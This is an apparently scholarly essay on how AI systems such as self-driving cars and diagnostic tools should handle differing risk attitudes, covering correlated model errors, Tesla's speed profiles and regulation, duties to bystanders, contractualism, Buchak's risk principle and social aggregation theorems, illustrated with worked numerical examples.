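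The lane-changing car shows that what looks like the first kind can also involve the second. Pedestrians trip independently of one another, but the same software estimates the danger in every car. If the true chance of a crash with the car behind is 0.2% instead of the estimated 0.1%, changing lanes kills 400 people over 100,000 such moments, more than the 300 killed by staying in lane. A gradual rollout gives the company a chance to discover such an error while few cars are on the road.

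### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

Using several suppliers protects a deployer only if their systems fail at different times. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

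The researchers also simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. About 20% of applicants got no interview from any firm. If each firm had chosen applicants independently at random, the figure would have been 0.3%. Some of this agreement is justified, since a poorly qualified applicant should do badly everywhere, but when one model misjudges an applicant, the others may make the same mistake.

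Later studies also found that AI models tend to make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors (1 would mean the errors rise and fall exactly together). The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, though that range comes from other research. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Weaker models may have lowered the vote's accuracy, but shared mistakes kept the other models from correcting them.

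These studies gave different models the same questions and found that a second model is a poor backup for the first, so ten suppliers offer less protection than the table suggests. The studies don't show that models fail together across 100 different rescues, which would require a common cause, such as an unusual flood that none of the models can handle.

### Letting users choose their own setting

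Developers could give users a risk setting instead of imposing one attitude on everyone. The liberal argument for this is that reasonable people disagree about risk, so companies and governments should stay neutral and let each person decide. On this view, a fixed setting would be paternalistic. But as Thoma points out, overriding a choice is paternalistic only if the choice belonged to that person. Travellers are entitled to choose their own margin for catching a flight, but car owners aren't entitled to decide alone how much danger their cars pose to cyclists.

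Letting people choose their own settings can also leave everyone worse off. Thoma cites an argument by Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller about self-driving cars that let their owners choose between selfish and altruistic behaviour. Suppose the selfish setting lowers the owner's yearly risk of serious injury by 1 in 100,000 but raises other people's by a total of 3 in 100,000. Each owner is safer with the selfish setting, whatever the others do, but if everyone chooses it, each person's risk goes up by about 2 in 100,000. All of them would then have reason to support a mandatory altruistic setting, whatever their risk attitudes. In the rescue example, by contrast, one coordinator's choice doesn't affect another's rescue, so a cautious coordinator gains nothing by accepting a common rule.

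### Tesla's driving profiles

Tesla already sells cars with something like a risk setting. The owner's manual page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* lists five speed profiles for Tesla's driver-assistance system. Sloth, the default, stays under the speed limit. Chill keeps to slower lanes, and Standard matches the traffic. Hurry drives faster and changes lanes more often, and Mad Max is faster still and changes lanes even more. The driver has to pay attention throughout and remains responsible.

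A driver's choice of profile depends on how much the driver values time and who bears the danger, as well as on risk attitude. Suppose a fast profile saves the driver time worth $5 a trip and adds an average of $2 in accident costs for the driver and $4 for other people. A risk-neutral driver who ignores the other people will choose it, although its total cost of $6 exceeds its benefit. A cautious driver who counts the $2 as $4 but also ignores the other people will choose it too.

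In October 2025 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked Tesla for information about Mad Max, one of the faster settings, after drivers reported that it could exceed speed limits. Reuters' *US agency asks Tesla about 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode* (2025) quotes the agency as saying that the person behind the wheel is "fully responsible". Earlier that month, NHTSA had opened an investigation into 2.9 million Teslas, based on 58 reports of traffic violations that included 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025). That investigation covers the whole driver assistance system, so the figures don't show whether faster settings cause more crashes.

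A driver's consent wasn't enough to keep an earlier Tesla feature in use. Claims Journal (2022) reports that drivers who chose an "Assertive" mode could let the car roll through some stop signs. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037*, the car did this only at all-way stops, below 5.6 mph, and when it detected no relevant cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries, but it recalled 53,822 vehicles in January 2022 after NHTSA raised questions.

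Tesla's Australian menu runs from Sloth to Hurry, without Mad Max, according to The Driven. Tesla offers no named profiles in Europe, but its *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* for the Netherlands describes a "Speed Offset" that lets drivers set a maximum speed some percentage above the limit.

European regulators disagree about whether that is acceptable. The Dutch regulator approved the system in April 2026. Sweden's Transport Administration recommended that EU countries vote against EU-wide approval unless Tesla disabled the speeding feature (newmobility.news, *Sweden asks EU to reject Tesla FSD over speeding issues*, 2026). An Estonian official told Reuters that speeding was a concern but that Estonia had approved the system because the driver keeps ultimate responsibility (Claims Journal, 2026).

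Estonia's reason determines whom to blame after a crash, but not how much danger a driver may impose on others beforehand. That second question arises in practice. *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits* (Sinkewicz, 2026) describes tests by a Belgian road-safety group in which the system broke the limit in most of the 30 km/h zones tested around Brussels and tried to illegally pass cyclists, who have no say in the setting of the car behind them.

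A regulator could let drivers choose any speed up to the limit and forbid anything faster. The best objection is that driving much more slowly than the surrounding traffic can also be dangerous. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that Chicago traffic sometimes moves at 20 mph over the limit, so cautious drivers speed up to keep pace. Matching the traffic may well be safer for a single car. But if a large share of cars run the same software, their settings help determine how fast traffic moves, and limiting all of them could slow everyone down, which no cautious driver could do alone.

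## How much caution is owed to bystanders?

A cyclist overtaken by a self-driving car hasn't agreed to its software, may never benefit from it, and can avoid it only by staying off the road. Even if a system should follow its user's risk attitude when only the user is in danger, that gives no reason to apply the user's attitude to the cyclist.

*Ethical risk for AI* (Douglas, Lacey and Howard, 2025) describes the difference using three roles that the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson finds in any risk: deciding about it, benefiting from it and being exposed to it. A robotaxi company decides and benefits. Its passengers benefit and are exposed, while pedestrians are only exposed. A company in this position has a reason to take more risk than it would if its directors were exposed too.

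Douglas and his co-authors define people as being at "ethical risk" if they depend on someone else's decisions about an AI system and that person might fail in a duty to them. A pedestrian is therefore at ethical risk even in a year when nobody gets hurt. Passengers depend on the company too, but they chose the ride and the company answers to them. Pedestrians can do little except campaign for a ban. Following earlier work by Maheshwari and Nyholm, Douglas and his co-authors conclude that the company dominates pedestrians unless effective rules and duties limit what it can do to them.

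Domination is a better guide to who needs protection than to how much protection they need. A company could dominate pedestrians even with a very safe fleet if no rules constrained it, while one that obeyed strict rules might still be free to choose between a steady system and an uneven one.

### A veto for everyone

The simplest protection would be to require the consent of every person the system could hurt. In a city of a million people, if one in 10,000 refused robotaxis, 100 people would veto them. The same rule would stop human drivers, delivery vans and wood stoves, because nearly everything people do puts somebody else at a small risk. Vetoes can also conflict. If one resident vetoes the robotaxis and another vetoes the human drivers they would replace, the city can respect both only by closing the roads, which endangers anyone who needs an ambulance.

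Many philosophers nevertheless believe that people have a right not to be put at risk. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, tries to solve the puzzles this creates by separating risk as probability from risk as a matter of what normally happens. If the right covers only harms that could happen without anything abnormal occurring, careful driving may not violate it. But the steady AI system's 2 harms a year are part of its normal operation, while a year with 18 harms from the uneven system might need a special explanation, such as a faulty update. The right might then have the awkward result of counting against the steady system while leaving people unprotected from the uneven one.

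### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson proposes keeping the right but allowing an exception when the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. For example, drivers endanger one another a little, but all of them can get to work, so they don't need one another's permission to drive.

This condition can rule out systems that a comparison of totals would allow. The imaginary city fleet from the section on safety rules had a positive risk balance but would fail the condition, because it endangered people who never travel by car and gave them nothing in return. The city could try to meet it by making the fleet slow down near crossings, or by taxing its rides to pay for safer streets.

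However, it's hard to know how widely to define the system. If it includes only robotaxis, anyone who never rides in one can object, but if it includes transport, medicine and everything else technology provides, almost any single risk will pass. The condition also leaves open whose risk attitude determines what is to a person's advantage. If each person judges by their own, the most cautious person again has something close to a veto.

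### Could anyone reasonably reject it?

Contractualists think that a moral rule must be justifiable to each person it affects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, T. M. Scanlon's version holds that an act is wrong if it violates principles that "no one could reasonably reject". Scanlon compares objections one person at a time, so small benefits to many people can't together outweigh a terrible harm to one.

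The result then depends on whether we judge before or after the outcome. Suppose robotaxis save each of a million residents ten minutes a week and kill one pedestrian a year. After the accident, the pedestrian's complaint is the loss of a life, which outweighs any single resident's complaint about losing ten minutes a week. But a similar complaint would succeed against human drivers, so judging after the outcome forbids almost as much as a veto does.

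Before the outcome is known, each resident gains ten minutes a week and faces a one-in-a-million chance of death each year, which most people would probably accept. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, and Aaron James both defend judging the risk at this point. The number of victims then matters without adding up different people's complaints, because a fleet that kills ten pedestrians a year instead of one gives each resident ten times the chance of being killed.

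This reasoning works best when everyone faces the same risk. If a fleet's cameras often fail to detect wheelchair users, the average of one in a million hides a much greater danger to them, and they can object to that. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* argues for a further change, discounting complaints by the objective risk rather than the risk suggested by the available evidence. This could matter a great deal for software. If the code already contains a flaw that will make a car fail to detect someone on an unlit road, a low estimate of the danger may reflect only the developer's ignorance and wouldn't weaken the victim's complaint.

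People who agree on the probabilities may still disagree about which risks it is reasonable to reject. A cautious resident might refuse a one-in-ten chance of a very bad year that a bolder neighbour would accept. Contractualists therefore also need to decide whose level of caution to use when judging whether a rejection is reasonable.

### When nobody knows the bystander's attitude

Buchak proposes a rule she calls the risk principle. When choosing for another person, we should follow that person's risk attitude if we know it, and otherwise use the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable.

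Buchak's example is an acquaintance whose sore shoulder is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and slightly help a pulled muscle. People could reasonably choose either for themselves, but she thinks we should give the acquaintance ice. Nobody could fault us for being too cautious, as long as our caution was reasonable, whereas a reasonable person could object to the heat.

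It is not reasonable to consider only the worst case. For example, if a pulled muscle were extremely unlikely, we should use heat. According to *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen, 2024), Buchak suggests that caring five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half is reasonable, but close to the limit.

The claim that nobody can fault us for caution is the weakest part of the argument. If the acquaintance has a spasm and would gladly have taken the chance, giving him ice leaves him in pain that we could have relieved, and it isn't obvious why he can't complain. Thoma points out in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* that this asymmetry needs a defence. Buchak replies that we need less justification when someone misses a better outcome than when they end up with a worse one, but a risk-neutral person would dispute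 this.

Buchak has also compared the choice to dividing benefits among a person's possible future selves, with priority for the worst-off. In a July 2026 talk, she argued that choosing risks for one person is closely connected to sharing burdens among many (Buchak 2026). But Thoma asks why concern for the worst-off future self should stop being a reason for caution once we know that the person is bold, since a bold person's unlucky future self is in just as much pain.

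Caution can also take away someone's only chance of a decent life. Suppose a minimally decent life scores 10. A safe option gives someone a life at 6, while a gamble gives a 30% chance of 10 and otherwise 4. The gamble is worse on average, at 5.8, but it is the person's only chance of reaching 10. Hecht (2021), in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices*, argues that we may sometimes choose the riskier option for another person even when it has the lower expected utility, and Thoma explains that Hecht has cases like this in mind. Jonker, whom Thoma also discusses, concludes nearly the opposite, that people's vulnerability is an especially strong reason for caution when we don't know their attitudes to risk.

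Hecht's argument limits the risk principle but seldom matters for bystanders. A new taxi fleet, for example, won't lift a pedestrian out of a barely bearable life. The argument could matter more when a health authority is choosing a diagnostic AI for a region with no doctors.

The case for caution is stronger for a pedestrian than for the acquaintance. The acquaintance would get the relief as well as the pain, while much of the benefit of a risky taxi fleet goes to its owners and passengers. A company that endangers people for its own profit presumably owes them at least as much caution as someone trying to help them would. Learning that a particular pedestrian is bold wouldn't change this much, because people who gamble for their own gain haven't agreed to let others gamble with their safety.

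### Three neighbours and an air filter

Scharding, in *Contractualism and risk preferences* (2020), objects that existing contractualist limits on risk ignore differences in people's risk attitudes, so some people could reasonably reject those limits. Because following each person's attitude separately would be unworkable, Scharding proposes permitting only risks that are acceptable given the population's average risk attitude.

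We can compare this with Buchak's principle in an invented case. A factory must choose an AI system to run its air filters, and three neighbours breathe whatever gets through. With the steady system, each neighbour is ill for 2 days every year. With the uneven system, each is ill for 18 days in one year out of ten and not at all in the others. The neighbours agree on these figures and consider each day of illness equally bad.

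The bold neighbour has the risk function √p, the neutral one has p and the cautious one has p to the power 1.5. The average is the mean of the weights they give to the bad year. The table also includes Richard Pettigrew's proposal, which Mogensen discusses, to average people's attitudes but give more weight to cautious people. We give the bold, neutral and cautious neighbours weights of 1, 2 and 3. The last row uses a risk function of the same form, about p to the power 2.6, chosen to fit Buchak's suggested limit.

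| Attitude applied | The uneven system is as bad as | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Bold neighbour | 0.92 days a year | uneven |
| Neutral neighbour | 1.80 | uneven |
| Cautious neighbour | 2.63 | steady |
| Average of the three | 1.79 | uneven |
| Average weighted towards caution | 2.07 | steady |
| Most cautious reasonable attitude | 4.29 | steady |

Under Buchak's principle, a factory that knows nothing about its neighbours should choose the steady system. The average attitude narrowly favours the uneven one, but if the cautious neighbour's risk function were p², the average would rise to 2.05 days and the choice would change.

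The cautious neighbour can raise Scharding's own objection against using the average, since it exposes her to a gamble that she reasonably rejects. Scharding could reply that using the neighbour's attitude would let one person decide for three, and that the average at least gives everybody some influence. Buchak would side with the neighbour. She thinks that if most people prefer chocolate ice cream, that's a reason to buy chocolate for a stranger, but that if most people would take a risk, that's no reason to impose it when a sizeable minority would refuse.

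However, Buchak's principle gives no clear answer once the factory has asked the neighbours what they want. It applies to choices for one person, and the factory can't follow three conflicting attitudes with one filter. The factory also has no reason to ask unless it expects the answers to be bolder than the default. A taxi company can't realistically ask every pedestrian, so the cautious default would nearly always apply to its choices.

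### A cautious choice that no bystander wants

The filter affects every neighbour equally, but most accidents harm only some of the people at risk. Suppose the two systems drive taxis in a city with a million pedestrians who are equally likely to be hit. The steady system injures 2 of them every year, and the uneven system injures 18 in one year out of ten and none in the other nine. Each pedestrian's chance of injury in a given year is 2 in a million with the steady system and 1.8 in a million with the uneven one.

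If every injury is equally serious, the pedestrians are like the accident victims in the rescue example, and every risk attitude favours the lower chance of injury. Even the most cautious pedestrian, thinking only of their own safety, should want the uneven system because it is less likely to injure them. A regulator who insists on the steady system out of respect for pedestrians' caution slightly raises each pedestrian's chance of injury.

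The regulator's mistake is to apply a cautious attitude to the city's total rather than to each person's prospects. Mogensen argues that respecting people's risk attitudes requires starting with what each person's prospects are worth to that person. Pettigrew thinks instead that a decision-maker can apply a shared risk attitude to the total, as long as that attitude is justifiable to the people affected. Mogensen finds this unconvincing when all of those people would prefer the other option, and it's hard to see how the regulator could defend the choice to them as respecting their wishes.

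The city may still have good reasons to avoid an 18-injury year, such as an overstretched hospital or residents' belief that a disaster is worse than scattered accidents. But those reasons come from how bad such a year would be for the city, not from any pedestrian's attitude to their own risk.

### Human drivers are a risk too

All of this assumes that someone will deploy one of the two AI systems, but often deploying neither is also an option. That option still exposes bystanders to risks they didn't choose, since keeping robotaxis off the road leaves pedestrians among human drivers. A cautious regulator may nevertheless see it as the safe option, like ice for the sore shoulder.

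Suppose human drivers in the same city injure 3 pedestrians every year, and the only AI system available is the uneven one. A regulator who applies r(p) = p² to the city's total treats the AI as equivalent to 3.42 injuries a year and keeps the human drivers. On average, this results in 1.2 more injuries a year than deploying the AI would, or 12 more in a decade. The people injured could fairly object that the regulator's caution didn't protect them.

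Buchak's rule doesn't favour the status quo as such. If bad winters made human driving uneven too, with 1 injury in most years and 21 in one year out of ten, the average would still be 3. But the same regulator would now treat human driving as equivalent to 4.8 injuries a year and would choose the AI. Apparent risk aversion may therefore be a preference for familiar dangers. A risk-neutral regulator who considers an injury by an AI more than 1.67 times as bad as one by a human driver would also refuse the uneven AI system.

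A taxi company can defend that extra weight by appealing to the common belief that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. If it deploys the AI, it causes the injuries, and if it doesn't, other people's driving causes them. That defense is much less convincing from a regulator, which licenses both kinds of driver and so permits one danger or the other. Morgan-Knapp, in *Nonconsequentialist Precaution*, similarly connects how cautious environmental regulators should be with whether businesses should be allowed to risk harming people.

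Contractualism doesn't clearly favor the status quo either. Before anyone is injured, the uneven system lowers each pedestrian's yearly chance of injury from 3 in a million to 1.8 in a million, so nobody in this example has a reason to reject it for their own safety. Once injuries have happened, somebody has a serious complaint whichever option the regulator chose, and a pedestrian injured by a human driver can object just as strongly as one injured by a robotaxi.

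There are better reasons to treat human driving as the default. Its safety record covers many decades, while the AI's 1.8 injuries a year may be partly a forecast, which even a risk-neutral regulator can doubt. Replacing thousands of drivers with one company also gives that company power over every street, and Douglas and colleagues worry about this kind of dependence. That power strongly justifies binding rules, independent accident investigations and a way to stop the fleet quickly. If those are in place and the evidence is good, the case for keeping the more dangerous drivers is much weaker.

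## Can differing risk attitudes be combined into one?

Binding rules can limit what a taxi company does to a city, but someone has to write them for residents who disagree about risk. A regulator could try to combine everyone's attitudes into one, as Scharding does by averaging them. Economists and philosophers have studied the general problem since the 1950s, with discouraging results. A regulator that applies one combined attitude to the total result may choose a system that everyone it consulted would refuse, and the methods that avoid this have other odd effects.

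### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi published the central result in 1955. Mongin and Pivato write in *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty* (2018) that people took time to recognise its importance because it didn't obviously belong to any existing field.

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem assumes that the people affected by a choice and "society", meaning whoever chooses on their behalf, all follow expected utility theory and use the same probabilities. It also assumes that if everyone affected prefers one risky option to another before the outcome is known, society does too, a principle economists call ex ante Pareto. Harsanyi proved that society must then rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities. He gave everyone the same weight and took the result as an argument for utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total welfare.

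A regulator could try to combine people's risk attitudes by adding their utility curves together, but those curves can reflect how much people value each outcome as well as how much they dislike risk. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that adding such curves doesn't give total welfare unless everyone is risk-neutral about welfare itself.

The theorem also forces people who care about equality as well as total welfare to give up either ex ante Pareto or the assumption that society follows expected utility theory, as Fleurbaey explains in *Assessing risky social situations*.

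### Two patients who agree on the wrong system

The problem gets worse when people have different risk attitudes of the kind Buchak describes. Suppose a health service must choose one diagnostic AI for two patients, Ann and Bob. The results depend on which of two equally likely strains of a disease spreads next winter. The table shows the extra years of good health each patient would get, and both value every year equally.

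Ann is cautious and gives the better of two equally likely outcomes a weight of 0.25, so she values system Q at 0.75 + 0.25 × 3.25 = 1.56 years. Bob is bold and gives the better outcome a weight of 0.75.

| | First strain | Second strain | Value to the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann with P | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ann with Q | 0.75 | 4 | 1.56 |
| Bob with P | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Bob with Q | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
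| Total with P | 2 | 6 | |
| Total with Q | 3.25 | 6.5 | |

Both patients prefer P, which gives Ann certainty and Bob a gamble. Yet Q produces more healthy years whichever strain spreads. It also distributes them more evenly, with a gap between the patients of 1.75 or 1.5 years, depending on the strain, compared with 2 years under P.

If Ann and Bob were risk-neutral, they would both prefer Q. The regulator could average each patient's years and add the averages, or add up the years for each strain and average the totals. Either way, Q would score 4.875 and P 4. With Ann's and Bob's real attitudes, the order matters. Adding the patients' own valuations gives 5 for P and 4.06 for Q, but adding up the years for each strain puts Q ahead both times.

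### Three principles that can't all hold

Simon Blessenohl presented this kind of case as a dilemma in 2020. As Cibinel's *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* (2022) summarises it, choosing for people with different risk attitudes sometimes means choosing either an option that everyone likes less than another or one that is sure to turn out worse. Nebel notes in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020) that Blessenohl's argument needs only fairly weak assumptions about how society should choose.

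Nissan-Rozen's *Weighing and Aggregating Reasons under Uncertainty* presents the conflict as a trilemma among ex ante Pareto, what Nissan-Rozen calls the Common Principle, and pluralism. The Common Principle favours an option that is certain to bring a higher total, shared more equally. Pluralism is the view that people may reasonably give an outcome more or less weight than its probability.

A regulator that gives up the Common Principle can approve P, knowing that Q would have produced more healthy years and shared them better. If it gives up ex ante Pareto, it can approve Q, but has to overrule both patients. If it gives up pluralism, it can tell Ann she is too cautious and Bob he is too bold, and claim that both ought to want Q. The regulator has the same choices in Blessenohl's dilemma, except that its idea of a worse outcome needn't depend on totals and equality.

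The Common Principle is hard to abandon because both utilitarians and egalitarians accept it. The conflict can also arise when patients' attitudes are closer than Ann's and Bob's. Nissan-Rozen shows how to construct a pair of options that produces the conflict whenever one patient is risk-neutral and the other departs even slightly from neutrality.

A regulator may not face such a pair often. The steady and uneven systems aren't such a pair, because the uneven system does better in most years and the steady one does better in the rest. The results rule out a method of combining attitudes that works in every case, but a regulator may only need one that works in the cases it faces.

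### One required attitude for everyone

The simplest way to remove the conflict is to require risk neutrality, as health economists often do in effect. But then, other things being equal, 50 more years of life for certain would be exactly as good as a coin flip between 100 more years and dying tomorrow. Nissan-Rozen calls this conclusion absurd. A regulator could avoid it by giving later years less weight or by counting the anxiety of not knowing, but would then have to measure more than years of life.

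Requiring everyone to be cautious, as Buchak's default does when nobody knows people's attitudes, would not always let the regulator avoid the trilemma. Nissan-Rozen states that the trilemma doesn't arise in Buchak's framework if everyone shares the same cautious attitude, but Mogensen describes two people with identical attitudes who both prefer one gamble to another, although the outcomes differ only in who gets what. The next table adapts that example, which is based on the Allais paradox, and adds a hundredth of a year for the worse-off patient under system S. Ann and Bob now both have the risk function r(p) = p².

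| | 89% chance | 10% chance | 1% chance | Value to the patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann with R | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.00 |
| Ann with S | 5 | 10 | 0.01 | 4.95 |
| Bob with R | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Bob with S | 0.01 | 5.01 | 5 | 0.07 |

Both patients prefer R. But S always produces slightly more healthy years and shares them slightly more evenly, so the conflict remains even with a shared risk attitude. Nebel reaches the same conclusion about Buchak's theory more generally.

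### Using the average attitude

In *Welfare vs. Utility*, Dietrich (2026) thinks that a risk-neutral society disregards people's attitudes to risk. Dietrich argues that Harsanyi's theorem supports adding up welfare only if we implicitly assume that society is neutral to risks in welfare, even when its members aren't. Dietrich instead proposes "risk-impartial utilitarianism", in which society adopts people's average risk attitude.

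Finding that attitude requires separating caution from the value of outcomes. Dietrich does this by assuming that a person's attitude to risk doesn't change as their welfare rises. For example, someone who finds an even chance of 1 or 2 units of welfare as good as 1.4 for certain must also find an even chance of 2 or 3 as good as 2.4. This assumption is less restrictive than risk neutrality, but it excludes people who become more relaxed about risk as their lives improve.

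The average is attractive because everyone influences it and no single person decides, but it doesn't give Ann and Bob the system they both want. Dietrich puts risk attitudes in the utility curve rather than in the weights, but we can average the weights similarly. The average of 0.25 and 0.75 is 0.5, which is risk-neutral, so the regulator chooses Q. No other averaging formula would help if the regulator applies the resulting attitude to the total and that attitude respects dominance, because Q's total is higher with either strain.

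A cautious average can also go wrong where a risk-neutral one wouldn't. In the taxi example, a regulator's caution about total injuries made every pedestrian slightly less safe.

### Do risk attitudes matter once the risk is over?

A regulator can respect unanimity by adding up the patients' utilities, following Harsanyi's theorem. Suppose Ann's utilities for 0.75, 2 and 4 years are 0, 5 and 8, and Bob's for 0, 2.5 and 4 years are 0, 4 and 10. With these utilities, both patients prefer P under expected utility theory. The sum is 5 for P and 4 for Q with the first strain, and 15 for P and 12 for Q with the second. P is therefore better by this measure whichever strain spreads, and the regulator can approve it without overruling anyone or accepting a worse outcome.

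The drawback appears when nothing is uncertain. Suppose everyone already knows that the second strain is spreading. Choosing Q would give Ann 2 more years and take 1.5 from Bob, but the regulator still chooses P because Bob's utility curve is steeper there. Ann loses 2 years of good health because she dislikes gambling, even though this choice involves no risk.

One defence of this is that cautious and bold people might both have accepted the rule in advance, since it favours cautious people when things go badly and bold people when things go well. With the first strain, for example, it saves Ann 1.25 years and loses Bob 2.5. That may satisfy people who can expect to be in both situations, but it's a poor answer to Ann if she is only ever in the one where things go well.

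Cibinel (2024), in *Welfare and autonomy under risk*, argues that the difficulty is not specific to any one formula. In one example, two patients can both be given one of two medicines. The first fully cures one patient and leaves the other ill, with each equally likely to be cured, so their welfare is either 10 and 0 or 0 and 10. The second certainly gives each of them 5. Both patients prefer the first medicine if they are bold and the second if they are cautious. A regulator that respects their choice and treats them impartially must therefore sometimes rank 10 and 0 above 5 and 5 and sometimes below it. The welfare in each outcome is the same whether the patients are bold or cautious, so something besides welfare must affect how good the outcomes are.

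Cibinel then proves that every theory that respects people's autonomy in this way either neglects the value of welfare in an important respect or, like the sum of utilities, gives some people's welfare priority because of their risk attitudes, even in choices without risk. Returning to expected utility theory doesn't avoid this problem, because the patients in the example can follow that theory and still be bold or cautious about welfare.

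In *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk*, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2022) find a similar conflict when comparing how well off individuals are. Suppose a single coin flip gives Ann and Bob either 0 healthy years each or 4 each. If risk attitudes don't matter once the risk is over, Ann and Bob are equally well off in either case, so they should also count as equally well off before the flip. They are also equally well off if each gets 2 years for certain. But Ann finds the flip worse than 2 certain years, and Bob finds it better. If we respect both preferences, Bob must be better off than Ann before the flip, which contradicts the conclusion that they are equally well off then.

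Three principles conflict: an option that is at least as good as another in every possible state is at least as good overall (statewise dominance), each person's preferences should be respected, and risk attitudes don't matter when there is no risk.

A regulator that gives up dominance can compare people by their certainty equivalents, but Fleurbaey and Zuber show that this can give strange results. In their example, there are two equally likely states. A cautious person will have an income of 10,000 in one and 40,000 in the other, while a risk-neutral person will have 9,000 and 37,000. Their certainty equivalents are 22,500 and 23,000, so the cautious person counts as worse off despite being richer in both states. By this standard, a regulator might pay for a campaign to make the public more willing to take risks with AI, even if its cost left everyone worse off and the regulator knew from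 the start that it would regret the campaign once the uncertainty was over. Fleurbaey and Zuber consider giving up dominance the least appealing option.

If the regulator gives up respect for individual preferences, it can judge every patient by one standard utility curve, but it may then greatly overestimate how well off a very cautious patient is when an AI system exposes them to a serious risk. If it lets risk attitudes matter even when there is no risk, it can count Ann as worse off than Bob when both have been equally lucky. Fleurbaey and Zuber find both options reasonable.

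The last option also requires someone to decide how to scale one person's utilities against another's. People's choices between gambles can't settle which scale is right. Multiplying all of Bob's utilities by ten wouldn't change any of his choices, but it would let him outweigh Ann almost everywhere. Fleurbaey and Zuber's *Fair Utilitarianism* (2021) uses a scale on which populations with more cautious people have lower welfare. Matthew Adler, a legal scholar, prefers one that makes cautious people look better off over a certain range.

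### Does a more cautious public need a more cautious regulator?

One seemingly obvious requirement for combining risk attitudes is that the regulator should become more cautious if everyone does. Hayashi (2020), in *Can we have a sensible definition of collective risk aversion?*, shows that this requirement, together with ex ante Pareto and expected utility theory, means society must always follow one person's risk preferences, as long as people's rankings of riskless outcomes stay the same.

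When a regulator adds up people's utilities, the same utility curves determine both how cautious it is and how much it favors equality. Suppose one person has 9 units of welfare for certain and another has 1, while a gamble would give both of them 4.2 or both of them 4.8, with equal probability. If both people are risk-neutral, the regulator keeps the certain total of 10, since the gamble can't bring more than 9.6. Now suppose both become cautious, and their utility is the square root of their welfare. The certain option scores 3 + 1 = 4 and the gamble scores about 4.24, so the regulator takes the gamble. It now accepts a risk it refused when people were less cautious, because adding the square roots also gives more weight to equality.

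Hayashi suggests either letting risk attitudes affect the evaluation of riskless outcomes or no longer treating those attitudes as tastes for which people are responsible. The second option would weaken the case for ex ante Pareto even when everyone agrees on the probabilities.

### Overruling a unanimous preference

A regulator often has good reason to ignore a unanimous preference. Everyone may want the same AI system because they have misunderstood its failure rate, or they may have conflicting beliefs that happen to favour the same choice. Cibinel therefore defends ex ante Pareto only for people who are rational, know what is good for them and share the regulator's evidence. Few real groups of patients would meet these conditions, but Ann and Bob do, so the regulator needs a different reason to overrule them.

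Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve offer one in their paper "Decide as You Would with Full Information!" They are defending equality, but the idea fits this case well. The regulator doesn't know which strain will spread, but it knows that it would choose Q if it found out, whichever strain it was. Ann and Bob agree only because they don't know either. Bob would want Q if they learned that the first strain was spreading, and Ann would want it if they learned it was the second. In both cases, the patient who wants Q gains more from it than the other loses.

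This is a strong reason to choose Q, but regulators can use it to overrule people only when one option is better in every possible state. A regulator that prefers the steady taxi fleet can't use it, because the uneven fleet would turn out better in nine years out of ten.

Nissan-Rozen doubts that anyone can give up unanimity only under uncertainty, because nearly everything we distribute is uncertain. Even a patient who receives a kidney doesn't know how long it will work. Nissan-Rozen suggests that a regulator that chooses Q may have to accept that a group can have reasons none of its members has. A health service could have such a reason to want more healthy years overall, and a city could have one to avoid a year with 18 injuries.

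Cibinel's *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* seeks a solution in the complaints people could make. On this approach, the regulator might defend P by pointing out that Bob wanted the gamble, so he has less to complain about if he gets nothing. With Q, Ann could end up with 0.75 years because of a gamble she never wanted. Once we count her complaint, it is no longer obvious that P turns out worse. But this defence weakens as the difference in healthy years grows. If Q gave each patient another ten years, Ann's complaint about the gamble would hardly be a reason to choose P.

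### When people can share the risk

If the table for P and Q showed thousands of dollars instead of healthy years, Ann and Bob could solve the problem themselves. They would choose Q, each take what P would have paid them, and split the rest equally. With the first strain, the surplus is 1.25, so Ann would get 2.625 and Bob would get 0.625. With the second, the surplus is 0.5, so Ann would get 2.25 and Bob would get 4.25. Each does better than with P whichever strain spreads, so they would accept this deal whatever their risk attitudes.

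Sharing can also let a group take a risk that each member would refuse alone. Suppose two hospitals consider an AI system that has an even chance of saving $5 million or losing $2 million. Economists measure how much financial risk someone can accept as a risk tolerance, in dollars. If the small hospital's risk tolerance is $1 million and the large one's is $3 million, and neither changes with wealth, both would turn the system down. Buying it alone would be as bad as a certain loss of about $1.3 million for the small hospital and about $0.2 million for the large one. If they buy it together and the small hospital takes a quarter of any gain or loss, the system is worth as much to the two combined as a certain gain of about $130,000.

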